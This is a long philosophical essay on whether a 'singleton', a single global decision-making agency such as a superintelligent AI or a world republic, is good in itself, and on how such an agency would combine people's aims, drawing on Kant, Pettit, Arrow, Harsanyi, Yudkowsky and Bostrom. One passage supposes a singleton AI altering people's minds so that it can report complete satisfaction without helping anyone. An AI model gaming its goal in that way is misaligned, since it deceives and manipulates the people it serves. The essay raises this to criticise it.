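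The answer depends on who holds that power. If the republic's officials could defeat all the citizens together, they would dominate them, whatever the constitution said. But if the citizens could remove any official who ignored a vote, then the citizens, acting together through their institutions, would be the agency that nobody can displace. They could even vote to dissolve the republic, because that would be the singleton's own decision and not a threat to it. A small group would still lose freedom, because it would face a majority it could never defeat, though minorities in many countries are in a similar position, and Pettit treats non-domination as a matter of degree. So the machine can interfere at will in everyone's choices, but a republic whose citizens really control it need not have that power.

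The usual republican remedy for domination is to change institutions, for instance by limiting an agency's mandate or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why this would fail against a superintelligence. To the extent that unelected bodies such as central banks are compatible with freedom, it is because the people who delegate power to them can still monitor, contest and override them. If domination comes from a gap in capability, a new constitution would not close that gap. It is also unclear what contesting a decision would mean against an opponent that far outperforms everyone who objects, and Pettit did not design his account to answer that question.

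According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Pettit also rejects a world republic, but on the practical ground that it is infeasible. He would rather see states settle their relations in international forums, with weak states forming blocs to resist strong ones. Others use the same ideal to argue for authority above the state. James Bohman compares democracies to gated communities because their citizens are free among themselves but dominate people outside. A divided world can contain a great deal of domination, and a well-designed singleton might contain less.

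### The claim of peoples to govern themselves

A people might object to foreign rule even if the foreigners would govern it better. This becomes an argument against all singletons only if we assume that peoples have a claim to govern themselves, and that a people governs itself only if it has final authority over its own affairs. No people within a singleton has final authority, so every singleton would then violate the claim, however well it ruled.

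Kant gives the claim some support in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He compares a state to a trunk with its own roots and says that grafting it onto another state turns a moral person into a thing. But he was writing about rulers who acquired states by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, so his argument doesn't show that it is wrong for a people to choose to join others. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) adds that Kant saw a state as the way a group of individuals organises itself politically, and did not think the state's rights were independent of theirs. If so, the individuals could decide to exercise those rights in a larger political unit.

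Self-government also probably does not require final authority. A town council governs a town even if a national parliament could abolish it. Under the invisible machine, peoples would make nearly all their own laws, but only with its permission, and they would have no say in when it intervened. Some would mind this a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the political theorist Glen Coulthard's argument that Indigenous peoples are not truly self-determining if they accept recognition on a colonial state's terms, because they did not create those terms. A similar complaint would apply to the machine, however much self-government it allowed.

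In the world republic, each people would help to set the terms, but a people of five million in a world of eight billion would have only about 0.06% of the votes if every vote counted equally. Other voting rules could give it more. Anyone who insists that each people have final authority over itself must therefore object to the republic as well as the machine. This position is consistent, but it is demanding, because it also means objecting to every existing state in which a people lives under a common government it never agreed to.

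The argument also leaves open which group should govern itself. Humanity hardly governs itself on matters that affect the whole planet if no institution can decide on its behalf. Catherine Lu, who defends the idea of a world state, suggests that under globalisation only such a state may be able to secure effective self-determination for all states, including democratic ones. If she is right, a people might have more control over its future as a province of a world republic than as a weak independent country.

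### The value of having many powers

The political theorist Michael Walzer rejects a global state partly because he thinks distinct communities may be good in themselves. He also argues that human values are so diverse that many agents should pursue them in different ways. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this second argument is instrumental, so it can't show that a single highest authority is bad in itself.

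Walzer fears that some cultures and most orthodox religions would die out under a global state, because they need more separation than its rules would permit. This prediction need not hold for the invisible machine, which might leave such communities alone more completely than any present government does. A world republic could also protect them by law. Nancy Kokaz argues that local communities need a global state strong enough to shield them from the homogenising effects of global capitalism.

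Every singleton does remove a narrower kind of plurality, the existence of several powers with nobody above them. If this plurality is good for its own sake, then every singleton lacks something good, including both the machine and the republic. We can test this idea by again comparing the machine's world with the same world without the machine. Someone who thinks the world without the machine is better, apart from any fear of what the machine might do, values independence in itself.

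Most of what people love about their countries would exist whether or not those countries were independent, so it is hard to be confident that independence itself adds anything. Having many states also allows competition between them and gives people the chance to leave a bad one, but these are practical safeguards rather than reasons to value plurality in itself. Even Kant valued competition between states at least partly for its results, since he hoped a balance of vigorously competing powers would bring peace and thought it would lead peoples towards greater agreement.

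### The case for a common authority

Kant also provides the best-known argument that the absence of a common authority is a wrong in itself. He argues that when two people live under a common law, neither may treat the other as an enemy unless the other has actively harmed him, because the authority over both gives each security against the other. Without that authority, a neighbour takes away my security simply by being near me and subject to no law, so I may compel him either to join me under a common law or to move away. Kant concludes that all who can influence one another must live under some civil constitution. He thinks peoples can injure one another in the same way, "merely by their coexistence", and because the earth is a globe, they cannot keep moving apart for ever.

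Kant thinks states with no court above them injure each other even when they are not at war, because each judges its own case. If they do fight, victory doesn't settle who was right, and a treaty ends that war but leaves each side free to find a pretext for another. So even after centuries of peace, two states' rights would still depend on each other's goodwill. This resembles Pettit's objection to depending on a master's goodwill, except that the states are equals.

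The invisible machine would provide security but not the lawful condition Kant wanted, because that requires public laws and the machine would publish none. He defined freedom as obeying only external laws to which one could have consented, and the machine's rules might meet that condition if they were good enough. But he also required equality, in which nobody can bind others by a law without being subject to it too, and the machine would not be subject to its own rules. He called a government despotic if it carried out laws it had itself decreed, so even a benevolent machine would be a despot in his sense.

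A good record would not have persuaded Kant that rule by a single authority is good. He remarks that Titus and Marcus Aurelius ruled Rome admirably, but their successors were Domitian and Commodus, whom a good constitution would have excluded. This objection would not apply to a machine that never died or changed, but Kant's requirement of equality still would.

Kant's argument therefore supports lawful common authority, which the world republic could have and a conqueror's empire would lack. The argument doesn't obviously require a singleton. Ordinary states give their citizens a common law even though a large enough rebellion could overthrow them, and an authority over states might give them a common law even if they could overthrow it.

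The cosmopolitan argument starts from a different principle. Cosmopolitans such as Charles Beitz think that all human beings belong to one moral community, in which state borders matter only derivatively. Many of them also want democracy to reach beyond those borders, for roughly the following reason:

1. People whom a shared decision affects should have an equal say in it.
2. Some decisions, such as those about nuclear weapons or the climate, affect everyone.
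3. So everyone should have an equal say in those decisions.
4. Only a common authority could give everyone an equal say.

According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), David Held holds that the world's population must have a direct say in the policies of powerful international bodies. He has proposed a global parliament. The invisible machine would fail this requirement completely, because nobody would have any say in its policies.

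The world republic would satisfy the principle, but something much weaker might too. Someone in Peru has no claim to a say in how a Norwegian village runs its library, so the argument supports a common authority over shared decisions, but not one that is supreme over everything else. Even cosmopolitan liberals have mostly not concluded that a world state is necessary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Held himself would spread sovereignty across several levels. William Scheuerman objects that some of the institutions they propose have core attributes of a state anyway. He has a point, because an equal vote does little for people if a powerful country can ignore the result.

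The reason people should have an equal say also matters. Some theorists value global democracy mainly because it would protect everyone's fundamental interests. Their argument is instrumental, and it would lose much of its force if a machine ruler protected those interests better than any parliament could. An argument for an equal say can show that one world order is better than another in itself only if people are owed that say regardless of the outcome.

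### Why Kant settled for a federation

Kant's argument about lawless neighbours seems to imply that there should be a world state, and in theory he accepts this. He holds that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. In practice he recommends a league that would protect its members' freedom without subjecting them to common laws and compulsion.

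Kant's argument against a world state is partly conceptual. A state has a superior who makes the laws and a people who obey them, so many nations in one state would be a single nation, and Kant was asking how separate nations should treat one another. This tells us little about whether they should stay separate. He also argues that states, unlike individuals in a lawless condition, already have a lawful constitution inside their borders, so others no longer have the right to force them under a wider one. That is a moral objection to creating a world state by force, but not to one that states join freely.

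Kant also believed that states would refuse to join. They "reject in practice what is correct in theory", so he settled for the "negative surrogate" of an alliance, which holds back war but is always in danger of failing.

Kant feared the despotism that would follow if one power absorbed the rest. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he prefers a federation to a universal monarchy because laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and a "soulless despotism" would crush the germs of goodness and finally collapse into anarchy. Most of this is a prediction. Modern communications may have weakened the link between a government's size and the force of its laws, and a singleton that collapsed into anarchy would no longer be a singleton. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* takes Kant to be warning about a state of states established by coercion. On this reading,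 he could fear universal monarchy and still regard a world republic as the ideal, which is how the encyclopedia describes his position.

### Rawls and the defenders of a world state

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls followed Kant in thinking that a world government with the usual legal powers of a central government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom and autonomy.

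Rawls's argument rests on the moral judgements that despotism and endless civil strife are bad, and that the political freedom and autonomy of peoples matter. Most defenders of a world state would agree. His claim that a world government must become a despotism or a fragile empire is a prediction, and a single free and stable world republic would refute it. A fragile empire is not a singleton, because it can't stop every internal threat. So if Rawls is right, any world government strong enough to be a singleton would be a despotism.

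*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* offers two replies to the fear of tyranny. One is that Kant wrote before war could destroy humanity, so the alternative to a world state is now more dangerous than it was. This doesn't make tyranny any less likely, though it might make the risk worth taking. The other, from Daniel Deudney, is that governments have often used foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxation, martial law and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

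Deudney's point has some force, but rulers can use internal enemies in the same way, and a singleton would always have possible challengers to watch for. He proposed a small, decentralised republic that would restrain and divide power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has more recently called a hierarchical world state impractical and argued instead for a federal order of mutual restraints.

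Alexander Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable but need not be highly centralised. It would need a common response to threats and a procedure for making binding decisions, but it could leave culture, the economy, local politics and perhaps even national armies to smaller units. He argues that weak societies would be safer in such a state than in a looser system, which could not protect them from powerful neighbours. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, also argues that world government need not bring global tyranny. These replies make Rawls's two outcomes look less inevitable, but there has never been a world state, so it is hard to say how likely a free one would be.

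Defenders of stronger global institutions disagree about whether there must be a single authority at the top. Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks there must be, because someone has to decide which level of government handles a question, and without sanctions behind that decision states would return to a state of nature. Thomas Pogge would give states ultimate authority in some areas and a world government ultimate authority in others. Tännsjö's world state would be a singleton if it could enforce its decisions against every challenger, but Pogge's scheme probably would not be one, so someone can support a good deal of world government without supporting a singleton.

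### Singletons as such and unaccountable singletons

Pettit objects to power that the people under it cannot control, so his objection applies to a singleton only if it is unaccountable. It also applies to unaccountable states, though a singleton's subjects may have less chance of escaping. Kant and the cosmopolitans give reasons to value common authority that is lawful or gives people a say. Those reasons don't apply to a tyrant who has merely defeated all his rivals, so they don't show that a singleton is good in itself.

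The objections that apply to every singleton are that each people must have final authority over its own affairs and that having several independent powers is good in itself. Anyone who accepts either should reject the neutrality claim. But both rest largely on intuition, and much of their appeal seems to come from things a singleton could allow, such as local self-rule and a variety of cultures.

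If those two objections are set aside, the neutrality claim still stands, but a singleton's value may not be wholly instrumental. If Pettit is right, the world republic would be better than the invisible machine even if both had the same results, because the republic's citizens would control the power that governs them.

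## How a singleton would combine many people's aims

Even if the citizens of a world republic fully controlled it, they would still have to turn billions of different wishes into one policy. A singleton would therefore do more than collect what its inhabitants want and manage the world accordingly. A bad result could come from how it combined their wishes, as well as from the wishes themselves.

A singleton need not consult its inhabitants, but one that tries to serve them has to choose a common policy and carry it out. Its powers help it carry out the policy, but they don't settle what the policy should be when people disagree.

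People who face a coordination problem can still disagree about which solution to adopt. Two states with 100 missiles each might both gain from a treaty that leaves one with 20 and the other with 10, but each would prefer to be the one that keeps 20. A singleton could enforce either version of the treaty, but to choose between them it needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's aims or preferences into one policy.

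### Votes that go round in a circle

Suppose a world republic must decide whether to settle Mars (A), leave it wild (B) or mine it with robots (C). Its citizens fall into three groups of equal size:

- Settlers prefer A to B and B to C.
- Conservationists prefer B to C and C to A.
- Miners prefer C to A and A to B.

A beats B, because settlers and miners prefer it. B beats C, because settlers and conservationists prefer it. But C beats A, because conservationists and miners prefer it. The majority's preferences form a circle even though every citizen has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

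The republic could break the circle by voting between two of the options and then between the winner and the third. If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes can decide the outcome for the whole planet, even if the votes are free and honestly counted.

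Majority voting doesn't always run into this trouble. Suppose the options lie along a single scale, such as the rate of a world tax, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. There is some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to this pattern. But a singleton might have to decide about religion, the settlement of space and the design of new minds, and it would be surprising if people's preferences on all of these fit the pattern.

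### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce one ranking for society. He wanted such a rule to meet five conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
2. It always produces a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
3. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, society's ranking does too.
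4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become society's.
5. Society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people agree with William Riker that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. That seems too strong, because Arrow himself called his conditions "value judgments", and a society might decide to give one up. But it would have to decide which one, and every choice has drawbacks.

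The Borda count violates the fifth condition. With four options, a voter's favourite gets four points, the next gets three, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the options ABCD and two others rank them BACD. B then wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter dishonestly moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 points and A wins, though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Borda reportedly answered this criticism by saying that his scheme was for honest people. A singleton that used the Borda count would favour the bloc that was best at misreporting its preferences.

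We could also relax the second condition slightly, so that society's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule this allows creates an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way whenever they agree and can each block anything they oppose. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council already have similar vetoes, and few people would call the Council a neutral way to determine what humanity wants.

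People could also grade options as good, acceptable or terrible instead of ranking them, and society could then compare the median grades. This method meets suitably reworded versions of all five conditions, but it assumes that people mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards might differ widely, an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

### Adding up what people gain

Rankings leave out how much people gain or lose. Suppose 60% of people get 1 unit of well-being each under policy X, and the rest get 0. Under policy Y, the same 60% get 0.8 each and the rest get 0.9. A majority would vote for X, because it gives each of them an extra 0.2. But average well-being is 0.6 under X and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.84 under Y, so a singleton that maximised the average would choose Y.

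Policy Z is the same as Y, except that the other 40% get only 0.1.

| Policy | Each of the 60% | Each of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

If people vote for whatever benefits them, they rank X against Z exactly as they rank X against Y, so a rule based only on rankings must treat the two choices alike. Maximising the average means choosing Y over X but X over Z. Helping the worst off as much as possible means choosing Y over X and Z over X.

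To choose between these rules, we have to make a moral choice about whether small gains to many people may outweigh a large loss to fewer, and whether it matters who is worst off. We can't settle this by measuring well-being more accurately, since all the numbers are already in the table. A singleton that calls itself only an administrator still makes this choice.

The economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for adding. His aggregation theorem, published in 1955, concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. It has three conditions:

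1. How good prospects are for each person follows expected utility theory. This means we can give outcomes numbers, called utilities, so that a prospect is better when the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, is higher.
2. How good prospects are overall follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

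Harsanyi showed that overall value must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the adding comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither likes coconuts. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. Now suppose instead that the coin decides which one of them gets the fruit they like, while the other gets a coconut. Each person has the same 50% chance either way, so by the third condition the two lotteries are equally good overall. If *V* is overall value, with Ann's fruit written before Bob's, and two coconuts count as 0, then:

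½*V*(apple, strawberry) = ½*V*(apple, coconut) + ½*V*(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both people is the value of pleasing Ann plus the value of pleasing Bob.

This derivation also has an implication that someone who cares about equality would reject. When both people get the same luck, they end up equally well off, whereas the other lottery always leaves one of them disappointed. Harsanyi's conditions imply that this difference doesn't matter. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that fairness can matter in lotteries too. If Ann and Bob both want a prize that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to Ann. But if giving it to either would be equally good, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann.

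The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that even people who dislike adding up people's utilities should accept it, because an AI that used any other rule could make a choice that was bad for everyone. One commenter replied that if someone dislikes a theorem's conclusion, we should ask which premise they reject. That seems right, and Diamond's example shows that a person can have a reason to reject one.

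Even someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's conditions has to choose the weights. In the choice between X and Y, equal weights favour Y, but X would win if each member of the majority counted more than three times as much as each member of the minority. The theorem allows both weightings. To set the weights in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, we have to judge how good it is overall for Ann to get her favourite fruit while Bob gets his least favourite, which is the kind of question we might have hoped to use the theorem to answer.

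It is also unclear what quantity the theorem adds up. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* summarises the economist Amartya Sen's objection that Harsanyi didn't connect the utilities in his theorem with well-being. Those utilities describe how people evaluate risks, so a cautious person and a bold one might get the same enjoyment from the same life and still have differently shaped utility scales.

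### Bargaining and a moral parliament

Groups could also negotiate a policy. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, the result depends on what each side would get if the talks failed. Suppose two blocs are dividing 100 units of resources, and a war would leave the stronger with 40 and the weaker with 10. If each bloc values every unit equally, Nash's solution splits the 50 units that a war would destroy equally between them, so the stronger bloc gets 65 and the weaker gets 35. If the weaker bloc armed itself until it could expect 30 from a war, and the stronger could still expect 40, the weaker bloc's share would rise to 45.

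Bargaining rewards the ability to threaten others. Before a singleton forms, that is part of its appeal, because it gives powerful groups a reason to join peacefully. But it also makes bargaining a much less attractive way to find out what policy is best, because children, the very poor and people without weapons have little to threaten anyone with. Once a singleton exists, nobody outside it can credibly threaten it, and the singleton decides what people get if talks fail.

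Bargaining can also conflict with Harsanyi's conditions. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines one agent that wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants the same amount turned into staples. Each has a 30% chance of winning a war. Giving either the universe for certain would leave the other worse off than fighting, but a coin toss would give each a 50% chance. An AI that had to leave both better off than war would have to prefer the coin toss to either certain outcome, which violates expected utility theory.

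Another commenter objected to requiring that nobody end up worse off than before. Someone who had kidnapped and enslaved another person would be worse off if the slave went free, so the requirement would protect slavery. Whoever sets up the bargaining has discretion over the starting point as well as over who may negotiate.

A moral parliament would give seats to moral outlooks instead of armed blocs. Bostrom proposed the idea for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates negotiate and vote. A singleton could do the same with humanity's moral outlooks. Suppose the delegates for one outlook held 10% of the seats and cared above all about cruelty to animals. They might never get anything from a series of simple majority votes, but if they could negotiate, they might give way on taxes and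 space settlement in return for a ban on factory farming.

Somebody would have to decide which outlooks qualified and how many seats each got. If seats depended on the number of followers, a popular but mistaken outlook would have more influence than a wise but obscure one. If they depended on plausibility, someone would have to judge that for the whole world. The delegates would also need voting rules, and they could go around in the same circle as the settlers, conservationists and miners.

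In the LessWrong discussion, one participant asked whether a parliament's choices would amount to maximising a weighted sum of utilities. Another guessed that they wouldn't, because a parliament as a whole probably doesn't follow expected utility theory, but thought nobody had specified the model precisely enough to prove it. So it is hard to say how a moral parliament would decide between two options, since the decision would depend on what else the delegates could trade.

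### Coherent extrapolated volition

People's present wishes may rest on mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. In the sense that matters here, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition".

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out humankind's coherent extrapolated volition, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and leave options open where they diverged.

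In Yudkowsky's proposal, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also suggested that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. A wiser humanity could then easily stop something, but would find it harder to impose a future that people today couldn't understand. He was unsure whether these rules belonged in the starting procedure.

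To choose between X and Y, the AI would consider what the majority would want on reflection. If they would be ashamed to take an extra 0.2 each when this would leave everyone else so much worse off, it would choose Y. But if they would still be selfish after learning more and growing up, it might choose X.

Yudkowsky's procedure could replace itself with something people would like better, so it needn't fix one rule for ever. But programmers must first define what it means to know more or to be closer to the person one wishes to be, and Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final results. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he writes. If an attempt went badly, he would let the programmers try another starting point, with perhaps three attempts in all. Choosing among three would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence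 over the future. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

These limits would make it hard for the programmers to choose a future that suited themselves, but would do less about the definitions, because learning can change what people care about as well as how they pursue it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. If we taught the hunter-gatherer computer science, he might come to care about the puzzle. It isn't obvious that he had wanted to solve it all along, or that he would have ended up with the same aims if he had studied music.

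Extrapolation could also turn out badly for a minority. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would remain selfish and vote to exclude the other 20%. He still declined to write a list of rights into the procedure, because he expected that at least three out of any ten he wrote would be wrong. That risk of error is a serious reason for caution, but leaving the rights out also puts the minority at risk, and the programmers would be responsible for that choice too.

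### Whose aims count

Arrow and Harsanyi both start with a fixed list of people. Someone has to draw up the list first, and no aggregation rule can do that by itself. If the people on the list vote on whether to add others, those others have no say in the decision.

Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive when the AI begins its work. Those people could then decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He includes infants, but doubts that the AI should extrapolate each infant's wishes separately. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that served only the baby's wishes might help it develop into something its parents would find very strange.

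Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that even a global democracy would represent only a minority of the beings that matter morally. Most of those beings will live in the future, and some are animals or digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. This weakens the claim that a singleton would be fair if it gave every living person a vote, though that might still be better than giving only a few people a vote.

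Digital minds would raise a further difficulty if people could copy them quickly. In a world of 8 billion voters, a bloc of 80 million that doubled its numbers every month by creating digital citizens would have a majority within seven months. Fixing each bloc's share of votes in advance, as Forethought suggests for a coalition of countries, would remove the incentive to create citizens for their votes, but new minds might then have almost no influence.

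The same problem affects weighted sums. As the LessWrong post acknowledges, an AI that added up the preferences of a changing population would give people, and possibly itself, a reason to create, destroy or modify others. Making people want what the singleton already provides would often be easier than providing what they want, so a singleton with mind-control technology could report complete satisfaction without having helped anyone.

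Future people can't vote, and who they will be depends partly on the policy the singleton chooses. Maximising total well-being and maximising average well-being always favour the same policy when the population size is fixed, but they can conflict when it isn't. For example, a future with 10 billion people at 0.8 units of well-being each has a higher average than one with 100 billion people at 0.5 units each, but a lower total, 8 billion units rather than 50 billion. An instruction to maximise well-being therefore doesn't settle which of these futures to aim for.

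Animals can't negotiate or join a parliament, but a singleton could count their interests in a weighted sum or appoint people to speak for them. Someone would still have to decide how much a hen's suffering counts compared with a person's. Excluding hens gives them a weight of zero, which also needs a justification.

### Leaving most choices to the parts

Someone might reply that a singleton doesn't need a single policy on most of these questions. It could do as little as Bostrom's nearly invisible machine. Yudkowsky similarly imagines that humanity's volition might choose "a small set of universal background rules", few enough for people to learn and understand them all. Provinces, cities and individuals would decide everything else.

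Letting people live under different laws would remove a lot of disagreement, because the world would not need a single policy on matters like diet or marriage. Some background rules would also be easy to choose. A majority vote, a weighted sum, a negotiation and a moral parliament would probably all produce a ban on nuclear war, so the choice of procedure might not matter much for that rule.

But people also care about what happens outside their own province. The republic could divide Mars into three parts and give one each to the settlers, conservationists and miners. The settlers and miners might be happy with that, but many conservationists would not, because they wanted to preserve a whole planet, not a third of one surrounded by cities and mines. Dividing Mars is itself a policy, and it treats the conservationists' aim as a preference they can satisfy on their own land.

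Sen proved in 1970 that a version of this problem arises for any rule that must work for all possible preferences, because respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting each person decide their own affairs. Suppose the provinces of North and South disagree about a mood-altering drug. North's first choice is that neither province uses it, its second is to use it itself, and its last is that South uses it. South's first choice is that North uses it and loosens up, its second is to use it itself, and its last is that neither does.

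If each province may decide its own affairs, South using the drug ranks above neither using it, and neither using it ranks above North using it. Yet both provinces would rather North used it than South, so the ranking is circular. A singleton could resolve this by ignoring what each province wants for the other. Many liberals would recommend that, but it means overriding a preference both provinces share for the sake of self-rule.

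Yudkowsky has a different worry about building an AI that gives each individual their own wish. Its designers would have to define what an individual is and how individuals may affect one another. If nobody could revise those definitions afterwards, the designers would have to get them right the first time. He therefore prefers to start with a collective decision, since humanity could later choose an individual arrangement but might not be able to return from it. His argument holds if the collective procedure stays open to correction, but if a majority used it to abolish everyone's independence, that might be irreversible too.

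A short list of rules can also permit terrible things. Yudkowsky gives the example of a rule that people may do whatever they like with their own computers, including creating conscious minds and torturing them. The rule is simple, doesn't interfere with anyone's private choices, and disadvantages none of the voters, because the minds it harms don't exist yet when the vote takes place. To protect those minds, a singleton would have to forbid some uses of personal computers and find a way to enforce the ban, even if most of its inhabitants wanted to be left alone.

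## What a singleton can do that a divided world cannot

In the 2006 note, Bostrom gives four examples of problems that a singleton could prevent: dangerous arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality after one party's technological breakthrough, and evolutionary changes that lead to a terrible future. He says only that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve them, so the strength of each example depends on what such a world could do instead.

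### Arms races

Suppose two states must each choose between arming and restraint. If both show restraint, each gets 3. If both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both arm, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

An enforcer could change this by imposing a fine of 2 on any state that arms, but it could also impose the same fine on any state that doesn't arm.

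| | No enforcer | Fine of 2 for arming | Fine of 2 for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 3 each | 3 each | 1 each |
| Only one arms | 4 for it, 0 for the other | 2 for it, 0 for the other | 4 for it, −2 for the other |
| Both arm | 1 each | −1 each | 1 each |

A fine of 2 for arming makes restraint each state's best choice, whatever the other does. A state that restrains gets 3 instead of 2 if the other restrains, and 0 instead of −1 if the other arms. Both states therefore restrain, and each gets 3 and pays no fine. These payoffs assume that the enforcer always catches offenders. Arming gains a state 1 before any fine, so the fine deters it only if the chance of getting caught is above one half. The enforcer needs good inspectors as well as the strength to collect the fine.

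A ruler who feared that peaceful states would unite against it might prefer to fine them for restraint. In a single round this would change nothing, because both states were going to arm anyway. But states that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep the peace without an enforcer, if each threatens to arm permanently as soon as the other arms. A state that breaks the peace then gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every later round. If each round matters to it *d* times as much as the round before, the peace holds when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, that is, when *d* is at least one third. A fine of 2 for restraint would destroy this arrangement, because mutual restraint would leave each state no better off than mutual arming. An enforcer with bad aims could therefore start an arms race that the states would otherwise have avoided.

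Arms races are expensive even when no war follows. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, counts 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War. Some people credit those warheads with preventing a third world war, and if they are right, mutual arming can have a better outcome than it does in the example. But deterrence has to work every year. An enforcer that could safely remove the weapons would end both the expense and the risk that deterrence fails.

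### The race to colonise space

Bostrom takes his second example from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In Hanson's model, a "seed" travels to an "oasis", such as a star, and founds a colony that grows until it launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonies make their own decisions, and their values vary, so some care more about speed than others do.

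Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey on average. Each frontier colony then has *N*/*A* successors on average. Suppose this ratio is above 1, so that frontier colonies multiply while keeping pace with one another. Some could give up a little growth, for instance by launching their seeds earlier, and pull ahead without dying out. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This can go on until the ratio falls to 1. A frontier colony that uses its resources to launch a million seeds will then have only one successor on average.

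Colonists who would rather stay and build a lasting civilisation fall behind. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, so even in his model the race doesn't destroy everything. In an online discussion in 1998, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

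A singleton could allocate the stars before any colonists left, though it would have to enforce the allocation across many light years. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. The singleton could postpone colonisation until it knew how to do this. This would give it very deep control over people's minds, and could make a mistake in the basic laws almost impossible to correct.

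In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) doubts that the race would waste much. He imagines civilisations that can turn matter entirely into energy and send probes straight to distant galaxies. Long journeys mean fewer generations, so selection has less opportunity to favour the most reckless colonists than in Hanson's model of many short hops. Using more mass for power also brings sharply diminishing gains in speed. If a civilisation makes a fraction *f* of its available mass into probes and uses the rest to power them, they travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Using 40% of the mass for power gives 80% of light speed, and using 86% gives about 99%. Sandberg concludes that the resources needed for speed are very small compared with the space a civilisation could reach.

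Rivals who had reached the highest practical speed might still waste a great deal by launching extra probes in the hope that one would arrive first. Sandberg also warns that settlers far enough apart can no longer enforce any agreement, so bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste. He thinks most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰.

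How wasteful the race would be therefore depends on how far colonists travel at a time and what they want, and nobody knows either. If Sandberg is right, agreeing on good rules before anyone leaves matters most. A singleton could help with that even if it couldn't govern the settlers afterwards.

### One party's breakthrough

Bostrom's third example is a state, group or individual that gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. This can be a coordination problem for everybody beforehand, while they don't yet know who will win, but it isn't one for the winner, who is happy with the result.

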